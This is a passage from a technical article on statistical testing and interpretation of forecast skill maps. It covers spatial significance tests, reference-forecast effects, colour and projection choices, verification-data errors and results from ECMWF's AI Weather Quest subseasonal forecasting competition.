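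In the storm example, the field was significant with a p-value below 0.001, but that result could not identify any individual cell with a trend. *Trends in the extremes of environments associated with severe US thunderstorms* makes the same criticism. *Detected changes in precipitation extremes at their native scales* (2019) favors the false discovery rate but also reports field significance as a separate line of evidence. Reporting both is sensible because many weak differences can make the field significant even if no cell passes on its own.

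Amanda Hering and Marc Genton adapted the Diebold-Mariano test to maps in 2011. Their test takes the loss differential D in each of n cells, averages it over the map and divides by its standard error:

S = (mean of D) / √[(1/n²) × Σ_i Σ_j C(h_ij)]

Here h_ij is the distance between cells i and j, and C is the covariance between loss differentials that far apart. The analyst estimates C by fitting a curve to how their similarity declines with distance. Gilleland (2013), in *Testing Competing High-Resolution Precipitation Forecasts*, says the test makes no assumption about the distribution of the underlying weather and is quick to compute. The test does require the average of D to be approximately normal.

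Allowing for covariance greatly changes the standard error. If the average correlation between pairs of cells on the Pacific grid is 0.03, the 2,229 cells contain as much information about the grid mean as 33 independent cells.

The average can also hide large local differences. If the model's MSPE is lower by 1 in the western half of a map and higher by 1 in the eastern half, the average differential is zero, and the test should detect no difference. Yun, Zhang and Li note that the Hering-Genton test applies to the entire field and does not compare forecasts locally. With squared error, the test is also still subject to the double penalty for misplaced storms. *Testing competing precipitation forecasts accurately and efficiently* addresses that penalty by replacing squared error with measures based on the distance between rain areas or on how far one map must be distorted to match the other.

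The *lossdiff* function in the SpatialVx software package applies the test to one point in time. A significant result then means that one forecast was better over the area on that date, but it is little evidence about other dates. With a long series of maps, it is simpler to average the loss differential over the area on each date, weighting cells by their size, and apply the ordinary Diebold-Mariano test to the resulting series. The averaging accounts for correlation between cells, and the test accounts for variation from date to date. This procedure also tests the sign of the pooled skill.

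### When a cell is not significant

A cell that fails the test may still have a real difference. Ventura and colleagues emphasise that none of these procedures controls the number of real differences it misses, and corrections for multiple tests increase that number.

Seasonal forecasts often have so few cases that a significance test will usually miss real skill. Suppose a model has a true skill of 0.3, its errors are normal and independent from year to year, and their correlation with the reference's errors is 0.8. With 15 years of hindcasts, a Diebold-Mariano test at the 5% level will detect the difference only about one time in six. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 100 years of hindcasts. A map could therefore have very few significant cells even if the model were better than the reference everywhere.

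A confidence interval shows whether the evidence is weak or the forecasts are similar. If the interval for a cell's skill score runs from −0.4 to 0.5, the test shows almost nothing. If it runs from −0.03 to 0.04, the two forecasts are equally good for most purposes. An analyst who wants to claim equality should decide beforehand how large a difference would still be unimportant, then check that the whole interval lies within that margin.

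If the p-value is 0.04 in one cell and 0.06 in the next, only the first passes an uncorrected 5% test, but the skill in the two cells may be practically the same. To show that a model has more skill in one region than in another, the analyst has to test the difference directly, for example by resampling the same blocks of dates for both regions and calculating an interval for the difference between their pooled scores.

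## What a skill map shows and how it misleads

A model can be equally accurate in two regions and still have much higher skill in one of them. The score in each cell depends on the ratio of the model's error to the reference's, so a skill map reflects both where the model's errors are small and where the reference's are large.

### Patterns that come from the reference

Suppose the seasonal cycle at a site contributes a variance of 9 to its temperatures and everything else contributes 1. An all-year mean misses both parts, so its MSPE is 10. Forecasting each month's mean removes the seasonal part and leaves an MSPE of 1, for a skill score of 0.9. At a site with no seasonal cycle and the same remaining variance, both forecasts have an MSPE of 1 and the score is 0. The monthly means are equally accurate at the two sites. In general,

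skill of monthly means = seasonal variance / (seasonal variance + remaining variance)

A map of this score would therefore only show how seasonal the climate is. Most references produce weaker versions of the same effect. Taking logarithms separates the two patterns:

log(1 − skill) = log(MSPE_model) − log(MSPE_ref)

If the model's MSPE is nearly the same everywhere, the pattern on the skill map comes from variation in the reference's error. The simplest check is to print maps of the model's and the reference's root-mean-square errors beside the skill map, on the same colour scale.

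Coderre, Knoben and colleagues (2026) give an example from river models in *The impact of benchmark selection on spatial patterns of model evaluation metrics*. For 960 river basins in North America, they replaced the mean flow in the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency with each of 20 simple benchmarks. Some benchmarks were statistics of the flow record, and others were extremely simple models of how a catchment behaves.

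The highest Nash-Sutcliffe scores were all in basins with strongly seasonal flow. The other benchmarks gave different spatial patterns, because each captures the variability of flow better in some regions than in others. Several strongly seasonal basins had a Nash-Sutcliffe score above 0.5 but a negative score against a better benchmark. In those basins the benchmark must have had a higher Nash-Sutcliffe score than the model, so a very simple method accounted for more than half of the variance in flow.

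Coderre and colleagues suggest using the lowest of the 20 scores in each basin, which compares the model with the benchmark that best captures the local flow. With this method, the highest scores came from a more even mix of flow regimes. Their map better shows where the river model improves on the benchmarks, but it probably understates skill slightly, as choosing the hardest benchmark at each site usually does. Neighbouring basins can also have different benchmarks, so the map needs a companion map showing which one applies in each basin.

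### Comparing two models scored against one reference

Two models, A and B, often have separate skill maps against the same reference. If their scores are SS_A and SS_B, the earlier formula for changing the reference gives A's skill over B directly:

skill of A over B = 1 − (1 − SS_A)/(1 − SS_B) = (SS_A − SS_B)/(1 − SS_B)

| Skill of A | Skill of B | Plain difference | Skill of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
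| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| −1.0 | −1.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

A map of plain differences would show all four sites in the same colour, although A halves B's MSPE at the first site and lowers it by only 5% at the last. Such a map understates A's gain over B where both models already have high skill.

The plain difference equals the reduction in MSPE as a share of the reference's MSPE. If the reference's MSPE is 10 squared degrees, a difference of 0.1 always means a reduction of one squared degree. The difference is useful to a reader who wants to know how much of the local variability the better model removes, but the ratio is usually more informative for choosing between A and B.

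The formula works only if both scores use the same reference and the same dates. It also works for pooled skill, because the two pooled scores share a denominator, but it does not work for averages of site scores.

Percentage changes in a skill score are even easier to misread. Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*, used machine learning to correct ECMWF's forecasts for three and four weeks ahead. For temperature, they report that the correction raised skill by 26–37% over ECMWF's own bias-corrected forecasts, which had scores of 0.07 to 0.10. By the formula above, the underlying error fell by only about 2% to 4%. (Their score is for probability forecasts, but the arithmetic is the same.)

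### Colours, projections and gaps between stations

The neutral colour on a skill map should be at zero, but plotting software often stretches the colours from the lowest value to the highest. If the scores run from −0.1 to 0.5, the neutral colour falls at 0.2, and a site with a skill of 0.1 appears in a colour that suggests failure.

A single cell with a score of −30 can squeeze all the others into one or two shades. Most map makers therefore clip the scale, which is reasonable if the caption gives the limit, the number of cells below it and the lowest score. Clipping should affect only the colours, not the values that go into an average. On a scale that starts at 0, like the one on Palma and colleagues' seasonal maps, a score just below 0 looks the same as one far below it.

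On a colour scale from −1 to 1, a model with twice the reference's MSPE gets the strongest colour, while one with half gets a medium colour, although both differ from the reference by a factor of two. Colour boundaries at −3, −1, −0.33, 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 avoid this, because each negative boundary represents the same error ratio as its positive counterpart, with the model and reference swapped. Cells without data need their own colour, such as grey, since white usually means zero.

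Map projections can make polar regions look too important. A rectangular map with equal space for every degree of latitude and longitude uses a third of its area for latitudes above 60°, which cover 13% of the Earth. The Mercator projection is worse, enlarging areas fourfold at 60° and 33-fold at 80° relative to the equator. An equal-area projection, such as Mollweide or Equal Earth, avoids this distortion.

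Counts of grid cells have the same bias unless the analyst weights them by area. A model that beats the reference everywhere except between 30°N and 30°S does so in about two thirds of the cells on a regular latitude-longitude grid, but those cells cover only half of the Earth's surface.

Interpolating between stations fills the map with scores that nobody has measured, and the choice of method can change their sign. In the earlier example of three sites, site B had a skill of 0.5 and site C had −2. Halfway between them, interpolating the scores gives −0.75, while interpolating the MSPEs of the model and the reference and then computing the skill gives 0.48. The second method is more consistent with pooled skill, so it is the better choice if a service needs a continuous map. Otherwise, coloured dots at the stations are better than either method because they show only measured scores.

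### Marking uncertain cells

*AIFS-SUBS* (Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues, 2026) presents maps for a machine-learning model that ECMWF designed for forecasts two to six weeks ahead. The maps use green and brown for skill against climatology, and blue and red for differences from the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), ECMWF's physical model. The separate colours make it harder to mistake one kind of map for the other.

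Dots mark the cells where the difference from the IFS is significant at the 90% level, based on resampling the forecast dates. The maps cover only 29 weeks, and Schloer and colleagues describe the differences as noisy. A map with this many tests should also control the false discovery rate.

They also warn that several of the areas where their model is significantly better get very little rain in an average year, which can inflate relative skill. An analyst could mask such areas or show the difference in millimetres beside the score.

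Dots also cover the colours underneath. An alternative is to fade the colours of uncertain cells but keep them visible. A cell with a score of 0.3 and a wide interval differs from one with a score of zero and a narrow interval, and a map that blanks out both hides the difference.

### Maps of the best model in each cell

Some comparisons replace the individual skill maps with a single map that colours each cell by which model had the lowest error. This hides how much the models' errors differ. A cell gets the same solid colour whether two models have MSPEs of 2.00 and 2.01 or 2.00 and 4.00. Chance alone can also fill large patches of the map with one colour, just as it can produce patches of significant cells. The model with the lowest error could also be worse than climatology.

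This kind of map also favours whoever enters the most models. Suppose one team enters one model and another enters three, and all four are equally good. If every pair of models is equally similar, each model has the lowest error in about a quarter of the cells, so the second team wins about three quarters of the map. The advantage is smaller if its three models are nearly identical.

The winning scores are also too high. If chance gives each score a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of three equally good and independent models will on average score about 0.085 above its true skill. Anyone who plans to use the best model in each cell should therefore test that choice on new dates.

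A fairer map includes climatology as a competitor, allows one model per team and leaves a cell blank unless the winner leads by a margin fixed in advance. Separate maps for each model, all on the same colour scale, show much more, though they take more space.

### Errors in the verifying data

The values used to check a forecast contain errors of their own. If these errors are random, with a variance of e² and no relation to either forecast, they add e² to both MSPEs:

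measured skill = 1 − (MSPE_model + e²)/(MSPE_ref + e²) = true skill × MSPE_ref/(MSPE_ref + e²)

Observation error moves the skill score towards zero without changing its sign. With true MSPEs of 2 and 4, the skill is 0.5. An observation error variance (e²) of 1 reduces it to 0.4, and a variance of 4 reduces it to 0.25. A model can therefore look weaker over mountains just because a single rain gauge is a poor measure of the average over a grid cell there. If the analyst has a good estimate of e², subtracting it from both MSPEs corrects the score.

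A constant measurement error can change the sign of a skill score. Suppose a thermometer always reads 1 °C too high, and the true MSPEs are 0.5 for an unbiased model and 1 for climatology. Climatology based on the same thermometer is also 1 °C too high, so its measured MSPE is still 1. The model's measured MSPE rises to 1.5, so its skill score falls from 0.5 to −0.5. Comparing anomalies from each source's own average removes the problem.

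Skill maps have gaps where weather stations are sparse, especially over oceans and thinly populated land. Many analysts fill these gaps with a reanalysis, which combines past observations with a weather model to reconstruct the weather everywhere. However, the reconstruction depends most on the model where observations are fewest.

A reanalysis can also favour models that share its errors. Let a² be the variance of the reanalysis's errors and c their covariance with the forecast's errors. Measured against the reanalysis, the forecast has

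MSPE = true MSPE + a² − 2c

For example, suppose a² is 0.5, two models each have a true MSPE of 2, and climatology has a true MSPE of 4. Both models then have a true skill of 0.5. The first model, whose errors are unrelated to the reanalysis's errors, has a measured skill of 0.44. If training on the reanalysis gives the second model's errors a covariance of 0.4 with the reanalysis's errors, its measured skill is 0.62.

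Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, point out that the top-scoring machine-learning weather models rely on reanalyses for both training and evaluation. They compared forecasts of Typhoon Saola in 2023 with an archive of storm observations. The machine-learning models predicted the storm's track fairly well for the first few days but predicted its intensity poorly. This is consistent with known intensity errors in ERA5, the ECMWF reanalysis on which such models usually train. Scoring the forecasts against ERA5 would have hidden part of this error.

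Schloer and colleagues also used ERA5 to start and verify their forecasts in a test on 2007–2011. They consider the comparison with the IFS fair because they verified both systems against ERA5. Using the same data for both is necessary, but the model that learned from ERA5 could still have an advantage. That advantage is probably small for temperature and pressure several weeks ahead, because forecast errors at that range are much larger than errors in the reanalysis. It could be larger for rainfall, because ERA5's rainfall comes mostly from its weather model rather than from gauges. The best check is a second skill map that uses independent observations.

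### The AI Weather Quest

Since August 2025, ECMWF has run the AI Weather Quest, a public competition for forecasts several weeks ahead. ECMWF says it now has more than 80 teams and 150 models. Each week the teams submit global forecasts of temperature and rainfall over land, and of sea-level pressure everywhere, for days 19–25 and 26–32, known as weeks 3 and 4. The forecasts are for weather that has not happened yet, so nobody can tune a model on the test data.

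Climatology is hard to beat at this range. Beucler and colleagues report that in ChaosBench, an earlier benchmark, models developed for ordinary weather forecasting often did worse than climatology after about ten days.

The Quest does not use MSPE. ECMWF's *Evaluation System* explains that the organisers take 100 past values for each cell, from five dates around the target date in each of 20 years, and divide them into five equally likely bins. Teams give a probability for each bin. Let F_k be the forecast probability of an outcome in bin k or lower, and let O_k be 1 if that happened and 0 if it didn't. The ranked probability score is

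RPS = Σ_k (F_k − O_k)²

Suppose a team gives probabilities of 10%, 10%, 20%, 20% and 40%, from the coldest bin to the warmest, and the week falls in the warmest bin. The cumulative probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, so the RPS is 0.57. Climatology gives each bin 20% and has an RPS of 1.20. The ranked probability skill score (RPSS) is 1 − 0.57/1.20, or 0.53. If the week had fallen in the coldest bin, the RPSS would have been −0.64.

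To score a whole season, ECMWF sums the area-weighted RPS over all weeks and cells before dividing. This is the same method as for pooled skill, and the formula for A over B applies. But RPS squares errors in probability, not in degrees or millimetres, so an RPSS of 0.06 is not comparable with an MSPE skill score of 0.06.

ECMWF's *DJF Awards Webinar* (2026) gives results for December 2025 to February 2026. Of the 18 teams eligible for a full-season score, seven beat climatology on the average of the three variables at week 3 and again at week 4. The leader was MicroEnsemble, a team from Microsoft and several universities. ECMWF's *DJF Period evaluation completed* (2026) names the other six, including ECMWF's own machine-learning team.

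The webinar slides also compare the IFS with LPM, a model from the Jiangsu Climate Center in China that came second at week 3 and third at week 4. The last column below is the skill of LPM over the IFS.

| Variable and week | LPM's RPSS | IFS's RPSS | LPM over IFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, week 3 | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.029 |
| Temperature, week 4 | 0.057 | 0.036 | 0.022 |
| Pressure, week 3 | 0.047 | 0.056 | −0.010 |
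| Pressure, week 4 | 0.001 | 0.020 | −0.019 |
| Rainfall, week 3 | 0.065 | 0.013 | 0.053 |
| Rainfall, week 4 | 0.046 | −0.005 | 0.051 |

LPM's rainfall skill score at week 3 is five times the IFS's, but its RPS is only about 5% lower. LPM also depends on the IFS, because it blends the IFS's forecasts with a recalibrated version of them. For temperature, it also subtracts each cell's average error over the previous four weeks. A simple correction of this kind beat most of the teams in the competition.

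Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Weather Quest*, compared the best model of each type with the IFS over the first two seasons. Only MicroEnsemble's MicroDuet, which also corrects IFS forecasts, was significantly better than the IFS for every variable and lead time. The best model without input from a physical forecast was clearly better only for rainfall, the variable for which verification against ERA5 is most questionable. ECMWF also compares the entries with other rainfall datasets, but those comparisons do not affect the rankings.

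The top scorers changed in the next season. For March to May 2026, ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* lists CMAandFDU (from the China Meteorological Administration and Fudan University), SBUHybrid and IgnisNeuralis42.

### Reading the Quest's counts and maps

Five models beat climatology at both lead times in September–November 2025, and seven did in the following season. Talib and colleagues took this as a sign that teams were improving their systems. ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) later found that much of the increase came from new entries. The number of models with positive skill was comparatively stable among those that had taken part in at least 80% of the weeks. Skill was also especially high in some periods, such as the current El Niño–Southern Oscillation event, so a rise from one season to the next may come from weather that is easier to predict.

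The ranking also has some of the bias of a best-model map. Each team can enter three models, and ECMWF ranks the team by its best one. A team with three different models will tend to rank above a team with one model of the same skill.

ECMWF publishes global skill maps for the ten leading teams, along with the percentage of valid grid points where each model has positive skill. This percentage doesn't measure the size of the gain, and it depends heavily on the length of the test. Suppose a model has the same small advantage everywhere, with an average weekly loss differential equal to a tenth of its standard deviation. If the weeks are independent and the average differential is roughly normally distributed, the same model will have positive skill in about 64% of cells after 13 weeks and 85% after two years.

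Guan and colleagues' correction improved rainfall forecasts in 98% of cells. That high share may be partly due to the length of the test, which had two target dates a week for nine years. They also measured improvement against ECMWF's bias-corrected forecasts, not climatology, so 98% is not the share of the world where the forecasts had skill in the Quest's sense.

Schloer and colleagues' maps use Quest forecasts from August 2025 to February 2026. At week 3, their model beat climatology across most of the globe for temperature, pressure and rainfall. The pattern was most coherent for pressure. Skill was negative for temperature in the deep tropics and for rainfall in scattered areas of land. Compared with the IFS, the model was significantly better for temperature and pressure over Europe and Eurasia and significantly worse over the tropical Pacific, a contrast that a global average would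 hide.

Some of the temperature skill on these maps may come from warming since the 20-year reference period, so *S2S-JEPA* (2026) removes a linear trend before scoring.

Scores for separate cells also cannot show whether a forecast makes sense across a region. In *Quantile Regression, Variational Autoencoders, and Diffusion Models for Uncertainty Quantification*, Tian, Charantonis and colleagues (2025) discuss their earlier method for wind forecasts, which added random noise to each grid point independently. The noise made the spread at each point more realistic but destroyed the correlations between points. Suppose the forecast errors at 100 wind farms each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with one another. The error in total output then has a standard deviation of 71, but forecasts with independent noise would put it at 10, even with the correct spread at every farm.

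### What the caption should state

A reader can check for most of these problems if the caption or a note beside the map gives the details below. The examples describe an imaginary map.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Variable, season and lead time | Mean temperature for June–August, forecasts issued on 1 May |
| Test period and number of cases | 2001–2025, 25 cases per cell, grey where fewer than 20 |
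| Score | 1 − MSPE_model/MSPE_ref |
| Reference forecast | Linear trend at each cell, fitted only to earlier years |
| Verifying data | ERA5, which the model also used for training up to 2000 |
| Grid and projection | 2.5° cells, equal-area projection, no smoothing |
| Colour scale | Neutral at 0, clipped at −1, with 14 cells below the limit and a lowest score of −6.2 |
| Uncertainty | Dots where the loss differential is significant, with a false discovery rate of 10% and a p-value threshold of 0.004 |
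| Score for the whole area | Pooled skill of 0.12, weighted by area, with a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.20 |
| Choice of model | Best of four versions on 1981–2000, chosen before the test |
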